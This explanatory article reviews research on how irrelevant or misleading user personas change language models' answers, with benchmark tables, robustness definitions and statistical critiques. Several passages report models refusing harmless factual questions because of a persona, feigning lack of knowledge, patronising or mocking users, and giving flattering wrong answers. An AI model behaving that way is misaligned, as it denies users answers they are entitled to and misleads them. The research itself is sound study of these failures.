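# How irrelevant and misleading user personas affect language models, and what can be done about it

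## What a user persona is, and when a model should ignore it

A large language model (LLM) answers a question by continuing a text, called the prompt, that contains the question. If the prompt contains only the question, the model has no information about who is asking, so a ten-year-old and a pharmacist who ask how aspirin works will get much the same answer. Personalization means giving the model information about the user so that its answers suit them better. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all offer some form of it.

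Information about a user usually takes the form of a user persona, a short text that describes the person's traits, needs, interests or preferences. It can be a single sentence, such as "I am a vegan", or a page of notes that an assistant has built up over a year of conversations. A persona-conditioned model is one whose output depends on both the persona and the question.

Most facts about a person are irrelevant to most of the questions that person asks, but they can still change what the model writes if they are in the prompt. A persona that helps a model write a better recipe can therefore make its answer to a chemistry question worse.

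### How a persona reaches the model

Sometimes users write the persona themselves. *Who's Asking?* (Akpinar, Lee and colleagues, 2025) imitated this by putting a self-description before factual questions. Assistants also have settings, often called "custom instructions", where users write down their preferences once and the software adds them to later prompts, so a question about tax may include the user's taste in films.

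With stored memory, the user doesn't have to write a persona. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (Zhang, Liu and August, 2026) splits the process into steps: a model extracts statements about the user from past conversations ("user is a Java developer"), picks the ones relevant to the new prompt, and uses them to write a response. Mistakes can occur as early as the extraction step. In the paper's data, one request for a translation became the statement that the user "is learning French".

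A long conversation history does not fit into a prompt, so many systems retrieve only parts of it. Software converts each past conversation and the new question into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then gives the model the conversations whose numbers are closest to the question's.

The remaining method is to train the model. Janus-7B, for instance, is a version of the open model Mistral-7B trained further on examples of user preferences. It still receives the persona as text, but the training has changed how it responds.

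A user persona describes the person who will read the answer, and doesn't ask the model to play a role. Much of the research on personas instead studies assigned personas, which tell the model who to be. *Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator?* (Luz de Araujo and Roth, 2024) put the sentence "You are a ..." before test questions and completed it with 162 different roles. On a test of popular misconceptions, GPT-3.5 scored 38.56 percentage points higher in its best role than in its worst, which was a person with a fascist ideology. The prompt had asked the model to act differently, so some of this gap arguably comes from the model following instructions.

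Models sometimes mistake a description of the user for a role they should play. Akpinar and colleagues gave a model a user's description of themselves as an orthodontist and asked which river flows through the Iron Gate, a gorge in Europe. The model had correctly named the Danube without the persona, but with it, the model replied as if it were the orthodontist and said that its knowledge was of dentistry.

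### A definition of robustness

Okite, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking and Improving LLM Robustness for Personalized Generation*, supply a notation for all this. A model M receives a question x and a set P of facts about the user, and produces a response:

y = M(x, P)

They then define three yes-or-no quantities. Acc(y) is 1 if the response is factually correct. PrefRel(x, P) is 1 if at least one item in P is relevant to the question. Followed(y, P) is 1 if the response makes appropriate use of a relevant item. Whether a response counts as robust depends on the case:

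- If P contains something relevant, the response must be correct and must also follow the relevant item.
- If P contains nothing relevant, or is empty, the response only has to be correct.

In words, a robust model uses what is relevant, ignores what is not, and stays factually correct throughout.

Okite and colleagues define the requirement in words as ignoring irrelevant facts about the user, but their formula is less strict. When every fact is irrelevant, the formula checks only whether the answer is correct. A correct definition of natural language processing that digresses into tofu recipes because the user is vegan would pass. Much of what annoys people about over-personalization, meaning the use of personal information where it does not help or does harm, is irrelevant material like this in a correct answer, which an accuracy score does not measure.

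The formula also treats PrefRel as known. Okite and colleagues knew it because they built the test themselves. A model drafted the relevant preferences, which they checked by hand, and they took the irrelevant ones from an existing collection on topics such as shopping, travel and entertainment. A deployed assistant has no such labels, so it has to work out PrefRel for each question. A step that does this before the assistant writes its answer is called a relevance gate.

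### Irrelevant, misleading, and hard to say

An irrelevant persona should make no difference to a good answer. For example, Akpinar and colleagues used a question about where Jürgen Aschoff, a pioneer of research on biological rhythms, studied medicine. One of the personas they paired with it was an aspiring shipbroker, whose career plans have no bearing on which university Aschoff attended.

A misleading persona is false or outdated, or pulls the model toward a wrong answer. For the same question about where Aschoff studied, Akpinar and colleagues also wrote a conspiracy theorist who believes that powerful institutions have manipulated academic records. Like the shipbroker persona, this one has no bearing on the correct answer. But it suggests that the user would distrust that answer, and a model that accommodates its users may go along with him.

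Irrelevant context can reduce a model's support for the right answer nearly as much as misleading context does. *The Intrusion Pathway* (Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) studies context that has nothing to do with users. In its running example, it measures how a sentence placed before "The capital of Germany is" changes the logit of "Berlin", the raw score from which a model computes the word's probability. The false claim that the capital is Munich lowered the logit by 2.6, the remark that computers are useful lowered it by 1.1, and a longer sentence about computers lowered it by 2.3. This is a single example, and the false claim also suggests a rival answer, which the sentences about computers do not.

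Whether a persona is relevant depends on the question. The fact that a user is vegan is irrelevant when they ask for the definition of natural language processing, but decisive when they ask for a dinner recipe. If the user went back to eating meat last year and the stored profile still says they are vegan, that detail is misleading for the recipe and still irrelevant to the definition.

A user's traits can be relevant even when the question doesn't mention them. For example, someone may ask how much of a painkiller is safe to take without giving their age, but a child needs a different answer from an adult. *LUCid* (Okite, Misra and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 1,936 such questions, in which the information needed to choose the right answer is in an old conversation about another topic. A request for a workout routine depends on the user's age, and a request for nacho toppings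 may depend on religion. Even a factual request such as "Remind me of the formula for entropy" can depend on the user's field, because a physicist and a computer scientist want different formulas.

This is a problem for any gate that judges relevance by similarity of topic. On the 895 hardest questions in *LUCid*, a standard retrieval system placed a relevant conversation among its top five less than 1% of the time. The benchmark is a deliberate worst case, with relevant conversations chosen to be unlike the question and irrelevant ones chosen to be like it, so retrieval will be easier on real histories.

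Zhang, Liu and August told their annotators to count a fact about the user as irrelevant only if the response would be the same without it. "The response" has to mean the one a good answerer would give, and people disagree about what that is. If it meant whatever a given model writes, the shipbroker would be relevant every time he misled the model. Across 3,969 pairs of a prompt and a user attribute, each of three annotators marked about 20% as relevant, with only moderate agreement among them. Five language models marked 40 to 60%. One small model judged that "the user is creative" mattered to a basic factual question because the explanation could connect to creative processes. One can construct a link like that between almost any person and any question, so a permissive relevance check would accept nearly any attribute.

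Akpinar and colleagues hold that a model may adapt the phrasing and complexity of a response to the user, but should keep the factual content the same. On this view, for example, the schoolchild and the medical historian should get differently worded answers that name the same university. The rule works well when a question has one correct answer, but it does not cover the entropy question, where the user's field properly determines the content. Adapting the style can also affect the content. Okite and colleagues found that a preference for concise answers sometimes led models to cut reasoning steps they needed to get the answer right.

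### Abstaining is not refusing

When a persona is irrelevant, the model should ignore it and answer as if nobody had supplied one, which is called abstention. Papers also use "abstain" to mean refusal, where the model declines to answer the question at all. This is unfortunate, because refusal is one of the ways a model can fail here.

A model that correctly notices a persona is irrelevant can either ignore the persona or decline to answer. Akpinar and colleagues asked a model who invented the hovercraft and told it the user was a professional swimmer from Colombia. The model correctly noted that the question did not seem related to the user's background, but then declined to answer. It should have ignored the persona and named Christopher Cockerell, as it did when it had no persona. Readers who see that a model "abstained" in some share of cases need to check whether the user got an answer.

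### Testing with and without the persona

In the basic experiment, a model answers a set of questions with known answers twice, once without the persona and once with it. The results without the persona are the no-persona baseline.

Accuracy with and without a persona should be compared question by question, because overall accuracy can hide changes that cancel out. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly on its own, and a persona breaks ten of those answers and repairs ten others. Accuracy is 80% both times, though ten people who would have got a right answer now get a wrong one. One measure that captures this is the breakage rate, the share of previously correct answers that turn wrong, which here is 10 in 80, or 12.5%. Akpinar and colleagues used McNemar's significance test, which also pairs up the questions but checks whether changes in one direction outnumber those in the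 other. In this example it would show no significant difference, because there are ten changes in each direction.

A model's answer can change for reasons other than the persona. One is wording, since models are sensitive to phrasing in general. To control for this, Luz de Araujo and Roth tested thirty ways of saying "helpful assistant". Scores varied more across the other roles than across these paraphrases, so wording alone does not explain their result. Another reason is chance. Most assistants sample their words at random to some degree, so a model that gets a question right half the time will often appear to change its answer between two runs, even without a persona. To correct for this, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, collected twenty responses per question in each condition and subtracted the amount of change that repeated sampling produces by itself.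 An experiment that runs each question once per condition cannot make this correction.

Then there is the matter of units. On PubMedQA, a set of biomedical questions to be answered yes, no or maybe, Akpinar and colleagues measured Claude Sonnet 3, an older model, at 40.17% without a persona and 18.05% with unrelated ones. That is a fall of 22 percentage points. It is also a relative fall of 55%, since the model lost 55% of the accuracy it had. Both figures are right, and they sound very different. (Random guessing among three options would score about 33%, so a score of 18% suggests that the model was often not answering at all.)

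The same drop in points is a larger percentage when the baseline is low. *Lost in the Noise* (Lee, Jo and colleagues, 2026) reports that adding distracting text to standard tests lowers scores by up to 80%. That figure comes from a model that fell from 32.4 to 6.3, or 26 points, when the distractors were written to resemble the question. Both scores are harmonic means over eleven tests. One very low score can pull a harmonic mean down, and this model's score on one test had fallen to 0.8. The ordinary average of the same eleven scores fell from about 48 to about 27, a relative drop of 45%. With random documents as the distractor, Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 77.8 to 70.8, or 7 points (9%).

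### Distraction before personas

Researchers knew that irrelevant text harms answers before anyone tested it with user personas. *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2023) added one irrelevant sentence to each of 100 school arithmetic problems. In one problem, Jessica is six years older than Claire, Claire will be 20 in two years, and the question is how old Jessica is now. The added sentence is about the age of Claire's father. A model of the time, reasoning step by step, scored 95.0% on the original problems and 72.4% on the altered versions. It answered only 6 of the 100 problems correctly no matter which sentence was added. Telling the model to feel free to ignore irrelevant information raised its score on the altered versions to 77.8%.

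Models have improved a lot since then, and the average effect has nearly gone. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang put about 10,000 tokens (word fragments) of meaningless made-up words in front of questions from four benchmarks. Accuracy changed by no more than 0.9 points on any benchmark for GPT-5.5, and by no more than 2.1 for GPT-5.4. But accuracy on individual questions changed much more, in both directions. On the tenth of questions where accuracy fell most, GPT-5.5 lost between 4 and 12 points depending on the benchmark, and GPT-5.4 lost up to 26. The questions affected in one model were uncorrelated with those affected in another, so nobody can list the fragile questions in advance. The models did little or no reasoning before answering, and allowing more reduced the instability but didn't remove it.

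Made-up words are also among the easiest kinds of irrelevant text for a model to ignore. Shi and colleagues found that accuracy was 63.1% when the irrelevant sentences were on the topic of the problem and 80.7% when they were off it. *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* (2026) similarly reports that filler without numbers had no detectable effect on arithmetic, while irrelevant clauses that read as a natural part of the story lowered accuracy. A user persona is fluent text about the person asking, so it is closer to the natural clauses than to the filler.

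## Factual questions asked by people with unrelated backgrounds

In October 2025, Akpinar and colleagues published a direct test of how irrelevant user personas affect language models. They gave six models factual questions, each preceded by a description of the user, and checked whether the models still answered correctly.

### The questions, the personas and the models

The questions came from five public test sets:

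- TriviaQA contains general trivia questions with short answers.
- SimpleQA also asks for short facts, but much more obscure ones. The best of the six models got about a third of them right.
- PubMedQA contains biomedical research questions, to be answered yes, no or maybe.
- GPQA contains multiple-choice questions in advanced biology, physics and chemistry, written by experts.
- TabFact shows the model a table from Wikipedia and a statement about it, and the model has to say whether the statement is true.

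Akpinar and colleagues took 1,000 questions from each set (GPQA has only 448) and removed any that might be a matter of opinion. They kept a question only if two classifiers both labelled it objective. One was a small statistical model trained on questions people had labelled subjective or objective, and the other was Claude Sonnet 3.5 with instructions and examples. The filter removed 2% or less of every set except PubMedQA, which lost 19.1%, leaving 809 questions.

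They then compared two kinds of persona. A question-aligned persona describes someone who might plausibly ask the question. For the question of where Jürgen Aschoff studied medicine, the aligned persona was a trainee chronobiologist researching the field's pioneers for a doctoral thesis. They drew the unaligned personas, including the aspiring shipbroker, at random from Persona Hub, a collection of short descriptions of people that software generated from web text.

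The two kinds of persona differ in more than relevance. The model under test wrote the question-aligned personas itself, and they could sometimes help with the answer. For example, one persona for the Aschoff question was a student of chronobiology research "in German universities", which narrows the search to one country. When a question-aligned persona raises accuracy, a hint like this may be the reason. The experiment also doesn't test irrelevant sentences about things other than the user, so it can't show whether descriptions of people distract models more than other text of the same length.

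The six models were Claude Sonnet 3, Claude Haiku 3.5 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 from Anthropic, Llama 3.2 and Llama 4 Maverick from Meta, and DeepSeek-R1. They came out between March 2024 and April 2025, and all now have successors. Akpinar and colleagues ran them at their default settings and reported one accuracy figure per condition, so differences of a point or two may be due to chance.

### An instruction to be objective

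Before the main experiment, Akpinar and colleagues tried a simple defence on the Claude models. They used a system prompt, an instruction that an assistant's operator places before the user's message. It began "You are an objective question-answering assistant" and asked for accurate, clear and concise answers. It didn't mention personas or tell the model to ignore anything.

The instruction still helped. Without it, unaligned personas changed Sonnet 3's accuracy on SimpleQA by 89.16% of its no-persona baseline. With it, the change was 57.93%. For Sonnet 3.5, the change shrank from 22.14% to 0.3%. The gains were smaller for question-aligned personas, which had done less damage to begin with. On GPQA, for instance, Sonnet 3.5's change went from 4.5% to 1.2%.

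In percentage points, Sonnet 3's remaining loss is only about 7, because it answered just 12.17% of the SimpleQA questions correctly without a persona.

Akpinar and colleagues kept the instruction in all their later tests, so their main results already include this defence. An assistant without it would probably do worse than in the results below.

The instruction is easy to add, and they report no significant harm to accuracy in other conditions. But it only partly prevents the loss. With the instruction, Sonnet 3 still had more than half of its relative loss on SimpleQA, and even Sonnet 3.5 lost 9 points on PubMedQA. Shi and colleagues similarly found that telling a model to ignore irrelevant information in arithmetic problems recovered only part of the lost accuracy.

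### How much accuracy the models lost

The table shows the percentage of correct answers without a persona and then with unaligned personas.

| Model | TriviaQA | SimpleQA | PubMedQA | GPQA | TabFact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3 | 87.60 → 59.97 | 12.17 → 5.12 | 40.17 → 18.05 | 31.21 → 27.56 | 80.60 → 81.81 |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 89.53 → 88.30 | 13.06 → 10.32 | 44.99 → 35.97 | 36.90 → 34.17 | 80.00 → 76.88 |
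| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 92.78 → 92.27 | 31.53 → 31.43 | 53.15 → 44.13 | 54.67 → 53.99 | 87.24 → 87.44 |
| Llama 3.2 | 78.50 → 78.40 | 4.53 → 4.03 | 47.96 → 39.93 | 30.75 → 31.44 | 64.32 → 61.11 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 89.05 → 88.34 | 22.16 → 19.74 | 49.44 → 45.12 | 63.55 → 63.10 | 88.64 → 87.44 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 93.31 → 93.31 | 29.10 → 27.29 | 45.12 → 41.78 | 62.64 → 60.36 | 91.16 → 91.76 |

Accuracy changed by less than two points in 15 of the 30 combinations of model and question set. DeepSeek-R1's score on TriviaQA did not change, and Sonnet 3.5 stayed within one point of its baseline on every set except PubMedQA.

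On PubMedQA, adding a persona lowered the accuracy of all six models by a statistically significant amount, from 3 percentage points for DeepSeek-R1 to 22 for Sonnet 3. Sonnet 3 answered 325 of 809 questions correctly without a persona and 146 with one.

Sonnet 3's two other large losses were 28 points on TriviaQA and 7 on SimpleQA. Relative to its baselines, though, it lost the most on SimpleQA (58%), followed by PubMedQA (55%) and TriviaQA (32%).

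The percentages in the table imply that unaligned personas reduced the six models' correct answers by a net total of about 990. Sonnet 3 accounts for about 525 of these, so much of the apparent size of the problem comes from a single model from March 2024. Most of the rest comes from PubMedQA.

Question-aligned personas did much less harm and sometimes helped. Five of the six models did better on PubMedQA with them, and Sonnet 3's score rose from 40.17% to 47.59%. Some scores still fell, such as Llama 3.2's on TabFact, which dropped from 64.32% to 60.20%.

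### What the models wrote instead

To find out why accuracy fell, Akpinar and colleagues took 2,000 cases in which a model answered correctly either with an unaligned persona or without one, but not both. One of the researchers developed a set of labels with Claude Sonnet 3.5, which did most of the reading. A case could have more than one label. The team grouped the labels into four kinds of failure.

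The most common change was in what the model seemed to know. In 868 cases, the model claimed not to know the answer to a question that it had answered without the persona. For example, one persona was a retiree who helps preserve the Salvation Army's records, and the question was whether knee strength, stability and walking ability are related in Parkinson's disease. The model correctly answered yes without the persona, but with it, the model replied that it had no relevant expertise and recommended a medical professional. In another 229 cases, the model withheld information because of what it assumed the user wanted it for.

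In 565 cases, the response pointed out that the person's background had nothing to do with the question. Some of these responses still answered it, but in 206 cases the model refused because of the mismatch, as with the Colombian swimmer who asked about the hovercraft.

Ethical refusals were rarer. In 65 cases, a model refused a harmless question because of something in the persona, and in 33 it steered the conversation toward ethical issues in the user's line of work. In one refusal, a user described as a skilled safecracker asked which European country's parliament is called the Vouli. The model said it couldn't help with illegal activities, although it correctly answered "Greece" without the persona.

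In 35 cases, the model adopted the user's identity as its own, like the one that answered a geography question as an orthodontist.

The 868 cases are 43% of a sample that contains only cases where the persona changed whether the model's answer was correct, so these counts are not failure rates. If a persona changed correctness for one question in ten, for example, 43% of those would be about 4% of all questions. The sample also includes cases where the model was wrong without the persona and right with it, so 43% isn't the share of answers that went from right to wrong either.

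Akpinar and colleagues don't split the counts by model. Sonnet 3 accounts for more than half of the net loss, so much of the sample probably came from it, and the counts may mostly reflect how that one model fails.

Some evidence suggests that models internally represent whether a user's background fits a question. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) added a sentence such as "For reference, I am a [profession]" to professional questions and measured how strongly the model's internal activity represented expertise. For nearly all professions, the measure was higher when the user's job matched the question than when the job was in an unrelated field. This doesn't show that mismatched users got worse answers, but a model that represents the mismatch could also act on it, as the refusals suggest some do.

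### Refusals and wrong answers

If much of the lost accuracy comes from refusals, the models still have the knowledge. In the Parkinson's example, the model could answer the question but refused because of the persona. Teaching the model more medicine wouldn't fix that, but a developer could train it not to refuse in such cases, or the software around it could detect a refusal and ask again without the persona.

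The difference between a refusal and a wrong answer also matters to the user, even though the two are scored the same under accuracy. Someone who gets a refusal knows they don't have an answer and can look elsewhere, but someone who gets a confident wrong answer usually has no reason to check it.

Sonnet 3's results fit the refusal explanation well. It scored below chance on PubMedQA, and its score dropped sharply on TriviaQA, where it had to recall the answer. Its score didn't drop on TabFact, where the table is in the prompt and a model can't easily claim that it lacks the information.

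Refusals alone can change a model's score substantially. Vals AI, a company that tests models, ran Claude Fable 5 on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports a score of 93.18% when the questions Fable 5 refused went to another model, Claude Opus 4.8, and 55.56% when each refusal counted as a failure. A reader who saw only the lower score might conclude that Fable 5 was bad at science. Anthropic's safety policies caused the refusals, and personas played no part.

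Personas can also produce wrong answers. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) tested GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and the smallest version of Llama 3 on multiple-choice questions. They put short user biographies before the questions, varying the user's education, command of English and country of origin, and counted correct answers, wrong answers and refusals separately.

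Claude refused 3.61% of questions without a biography and 10.9% when the user was a foreigner with little education. Some of these refusals closely resemble those that Akpinar and colleagues found. When a user with a Russian village background asked on what day of the cycle ovulation usually occurs, Claude replied that the question was unrelated to the fishing, cars and folk music in the biography, then suggested a different subject. It sometimes wrote to the same kind of user in mock broken English.

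Llama 3 refused less than 2% of the time for every type of user, yet in one experiment its accuracy on SciQ, a set of science exam questions, fell from 88.7% to between 66% and 77%, depending on the user's biography. Nearly all of that loss must therefore have been wrong answers. The drop for a highly educated American was among the largest. The wording of the biography seems to matter a lot, because another set of biographies, based on real PhD students, didn't lower Llama 3's score on the same questions.

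*When Personalization Misleads* (2026) also reports wrong answers rather than refusals. It finds that stored profiles and conversation histories can lead a model toward false statements that suit the user. Evaluations need to count wrong answers and refusals separately, because asking again after a refusal doesn't help a user who got a wrong answer.

### Experts, beginners, skeptics and conspiracy theorists

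Akpinar and colleagues also varied the kind of person asking, this time testing only the three Claude models. Each model generated its own personas, as in the question-aligned case.

The first set of personas varied in authority, from a high-school student with a science fair project to a recognized specialist. The experts did not consistently get the most accurate answers. On GPQA, Sonnet 3 scored 37.81% for the high-authority persona and 33.03% for the low-authority one. Haiku 3.5 showed a similar but smaller gap, and Sonnet 3.5 scored about the same for both. On PubMedQA, Sonnet 3 scored higher for the low-authority persona (49.2%) than for the high-authority one (44.62%).

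Reading level had a clearer effect. Users at the lowest level, such as a young student who likes learning about famous doctors, tended to get less accurate answers. On PubMedQA, Sonnet 3 scored 31.03% for them and about 41% for users at the two higher levels. On GPQA, Sonnet 3.5 scored 48.52% for them and about 54% for the others. The models reasonably used simpler language for these users, but the Sonnet models often also gave them wrong answers or redirected them to easier material.

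The remaining personas described the user's attitude. A skeptical user demands evidence. For the Aschoff question, the skeptic was a medical historian who wants to see official university records. A credulous user believes whatever they read, like a casual Wikipedia reader who never checks a source. The adversary personas, such as the conspiracy theorist, were meant to make it as hard as possible to answer correctly.

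| Model and question set | No persona | Unaligned | Skeptical | Credulous | Adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 3, SimpleQA | 12.17 | 5.12 | 4.73 | 1.71 | 3.63 |
| Sonnet 3, PubMedQA | 40.17 | 18.05 | 31.40 | 29.42 | 25.83 |
| Sonnet 3, TriviaQA | 87.60 | 59.97 | 78.30 | 49.39 | 41.99 |
| Sonnet 3.5, SimpleQA | 31.53 | 31.43 | 16.01 | 14.50 | 30.11 |
| Sonnet 3.5, PubMedQA | 53.15 | 44.13 | 39.68 | 41.41 | 52.53 |
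| Sonnet 3.5, TriviaQA | 92.78 | 92.27 | 91.18 | 92.29 | 92.39 |

The adversary persona cut Sonnet 3's score on TriviaQA by more than half but had little effect on Sonnet 3.5.

The skeptical and credulous personas are more worrying. On SimpleQA, each halved Sonnet 3.5's accuracy, while random personas from Persona Hub hardly affected it. Oddly, opposite attitudes had the same effect, perhaps because both descriptions raise the question of whether a claim can be trusted, which makes the model more reluctant to commit to an answer. Akpinar and colleagues report that skeptical users got more references, and that Sonnet 3 patronized credulous users and gave them unsolicited lectures. But they give no refusal rates for these personas, so the explanation is a guess.

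If reluctance to answer caused the drop in accuracy, some of that reluctance may have been useful. Sonnet 3.5 gets more than two thirds of SimpleQA wrong without any persona, so declining more often would also prevent some false answers. Accuracy doesn't measure this benefit, only the loss of at least 15 correct answers per 100 questions.

### Evidence from newer models

Nobody appears to have repeated this experiment on models from 2026. MIT News covered the presentation of the study by Poole-Dayan and colleagues at a major AI conference that year, but the study tested older models: GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.

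The closest recent work measures other effects of the user's identity. Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026), in *Wrong with Confidence*, tested five open models in May 2026, including Gemma 4 and gpt-oss-120b. They asked 50 harmless medical questions with no information about the user, and again as a patient, a physician and a pharmacology researcher. Stating any of these identities made the answers about 45% longer. In a separate set of 50 questions about safety, such as why one should never mix bleach and ammonia, users who claimed expertise got no fewer warnings. The plan was to score how complete the medical answers were, but the paper reports only their length, and longer answers aren't necessarily better. All three identities are also related to medicine, so the medical questions don't test irrelevant personas.

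Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues, in *User awareness in frontier models*, used tasks where the user's identity should make no difference. They gave Claude the names, e-mail addresses and professions of 280 users through Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant. In one task, Claude estimated its chance of solving a difficult exam question, without trying to solve it. Claude Sonnet 5's estimates were 1.5 percentage points lower on average for famous people in AI than for ordinary members of the public. The effect was larger for some individuals. For Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character, Claude's confidence that it would act as it had said in an ethical dilemma fell by 5 points. Across 24 models from six families, 22 reported lower confidence for her than for ordinary users, and for 16 the difference was statistically significant.

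So irrelevant facts about the user still influence recent models, at least when the user is someone the model recognizes. These effects are small, and neither study measured whether users got correct answers.

The older results give some reason for optimism about accuracy. Random personas lowered Sonnet 3's accuracy on TriviaQA by 28 points and Sonnet 3.5's by less than one, and it would be surprising if the latest models were as fragile as Sonnet 3. But Sonnet 3.5 still did badly when the persona was a skeptical historian rather than a random one such as a shipbroker, so a test of current models would have to include both kinds of persona.

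## Names, favourite colours and other attributes that should not matter

*Principled Personas* (Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a user's first name or favourite colour changes a model's accuracy, even though neither has any bearing on a maths problem. These details give a model much less to react to than the personas that Akpinar and colleagues used. Those described a whole person, with a job and often a reason for asking, so a model could react to the mismatch between the person and the question.

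### Twelve names and six colours

A single sentence came before each question, either "Your name is ..." with one of twelve names (such as Gustavo, Fatima or Yumi) or "Your favorite color is ..." with one of six colours.

These are assigned personas, since the sentence describes the model and not the person asking. The experiment can therefore show that one short, irrelevant sentence about a person is enough to change a model's accuracy, but not how a model treats a user called Gustavo. Many of the failures in the previous section, such as a model refusing a swimmer's question about the hovercraft, depended on there being a user, so they can't happen here.

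Among assigned personas, names and favourite colours are still the best evidence of how irrelevant user facts affect a model, because they give it almost no role to play. A model told that it is uneducated may give wrong answers because it is following instructions, but liking green doesn't imply any particular way of doing algebra. Names are slightly weaker evidence than colours because they suggest a gender and a nationality, and a model may have stereotypes about both.

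The nine models were small, medium and large versions of Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, three families with openly available weights. They ranged from 2 billion to 72 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), and all nine now have successors. The 27 tasks contained 21,575 questions with checkable answers, on subjects including school arithmetic, competition mathematics, logic puzzles, common misconceptions, and professional fields such as law and health. The researchers ran the models at temperature zero, a setting that removes the randomness from a model's choice of words.

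To measure the effect of a persona p on a task T, they subtracted the model's accuracy without a persona from its accuracy with it:

Adv(p, T) = accuracy with p − accuracy without a persona

Robustness is then the lowest of these differences among the irrelevant personas:

Rob(T) = minimum of Adv(p, T) over all irrelevant personas p

If a model scores 70% on a task without a persona, 71% as Yumi and 64% as Victor, and all the other names fall in between, its robustness on that task is −6 points. A perfectly robust model would have a robustness of zero. The measure was computed separately for names and for colours.

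Irrelevant personas had a statistically significant effect on 14% to 59% of the tasks, depending on the model and on whether the persona gave a name or a colour. The share was lowest for the smallest Qwen model with colours. It was highest, at 16 of the 27 tasks, for both Llama 3.1 70B with colours and Llama 3.1 8B with names. The largest drops in performance were almost 30 percentage points.

A 30-point drop because of a favourite colour is hard to believe, and the format of the answers may partly explain it. The researchers used software that found the final answer in each response by its expected pattern, so it could miss a correct answer if a persona changed how the model laid out its response. They don't report how often this happened. Large losses also occurred with relevant personas. One model lost 34 points on a task when the prompt called it an expert in exactly that task. So on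 some tasks, any added sentence about the model could hurt its performance, whether or not the sentence is relevant.

The experiment has no control for this, such as a neutral sentence of the same length that describes nobody. Luz de Araujo and Roth's 2024 study included a similar control, thirty wordings of "helpful assistant".

Irrelevant personas helped on 3% to 14% of the tasks. Because robustness is the worst result in the group, every name (or every colour) did significantly better than no persona on those tasks. It seems more likely that the prompt without a persona happened to suit the model badly, and that almost any opening sentence would have improved it, than that twelve names as different as Alexander and Fatima each made the model reason better.

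Luz de Araujo and colleagues found no significant effect of model size on robustness in a regression that allowed for differences between tasks and model families. The comparison may somewhat favour small models, since a model that gets most questions wrong has fewer correct answers to lose. Even so, the result provides no evidence that scale alone will solve the problem.

### How much of the worst result is chance

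The minimum of twelve results is a problematic measure because it will usually be below zero even if names have no effect. Each difference contains some noise, and taking the minimum selects the one with the most negative noise. If the differences are independent and normally distributed around zero, the lowest of twelve is on average 1.63 standard errors below zero, and the lowest of six is 1.27 below.

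Suppose a task has 400 questions, about as many as the computer science task in the study, and adding any name changes whether the answer is correct on one question in ten. If changes for the better and for the worse are equally likely, the net change across those 40 questions has a standard error of √40, or about 6.3 questions (1.6 percentage points). For a model that no name systematically helps or harms, the expected robustness score is then 1.63 standard errors below zero, or about −2.6 points. With six colours it would be −2.0 points.

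The true figure is somewhat closer to zero because the twelve differences are not independent. They all subtract the same baseline, so an unusually high baseline score lowers all of them at once. If half of the variance in each difference comes from the baseline, the expected score for names is about −1.8 points.

At temperature zero there is no random noise in the answers, so every changed answer is a real effect of the name, and 40 changed answers out of 400 would be a failure of robustness in its own right. But the score measures accuracy, and Victor's loss of 2.6 points would probably disappear on 400 new questions, where some other name would come last.

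Luz de Araujo and colleagues tested each comparison for significance, using a binomial test with the usual threshold of p ≤ 0.05, but they mention no correction for having picked the worst persona first. When a persona has no effect, a test at this threshold still shows a significant drop about 2.5% of the time. If the comparisons were independent, the probability of at least one false drop would be 26% with twelve names and 14% with six colours. Over 27 tasks, that comes to about seven false findings for names and four for colours. Both numbers are slightly lower because the comparisons share a baseline.

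The low end of the reported range is weak evidence of an effect. The smallest Qwen model showed an effect of colours on 14% of tasks, which is roughly what chance would produce. The high end, 16 of 27 tasks, is far above that level.

The standard Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of comparisons, would also be easy to apply. In the example with 40 changed results, it raises the smallest drop that counts as significant from 3.5 points to 5. The drops of almost 30 points would still be significant, but many smaller ones might not be.

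Two other results in the paper don't depend on picking the worst persona. In a regression on all the scores, names and colours significantly lowered accuracy on average. The effects were also generally similar across models, particularly within a family, whereas noise would not affect the same tasks in different models. The criticism also mostly doesn't apply to the tasks where every irrelevant persona helped, since chance rarely puts all twelve names above the baseline.

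Irrelevant attributes therefore quite likely do some real harm. They probably affect a smaller share of tasks than reported, and the worst-case score overstates the typical loss.

The worst case still matters because one name out of twelve can lower an assistant's accuracy for the people who have it, even when the average effect is near zero. Luz de Araujo and colleagues took the idea from earlier research on robustness, which scores a model by its accuracy on the group where it does worst. A fairer version would use half of the questions to find the worst name and the other half to measure its effect.

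### Three prompts against irrelevant attributes

The same study tested three ways of prompting a model to ignore what doesn't matter.

*Instruction* adds three rules after the persona. The model should use any expertise the persona implies. Its answers should match the knowledge expected of the persona. Attributes that don't contribute to the task should not influence the model's reasoning, knowledge or output quality.

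*Refine* takes two steps. The model first answers without a persona. It then receives the question and its own answer, with a request to refine the answer while adopting the persona. The first answer was meant to keep an irrelevant name from changing the final answer much.

*Refine + Instruction* combines the two. The model answers without a persona, then revises its answer under the three rules and a fourth about keeping to the required format.

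Across all nine models, none of the prompts improved robustness. They also reduced the benefit of expert personas. With the *Instruction* prompt, one model lost 38 points on a task when given the persona of an expert in it, compared with 34 points without any defence.

For the two models above 70 billion parameters, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen2.5 72B, however, the prompts brought robustness significantly closer to zero and kept expert personas performing at least as well as no persona.

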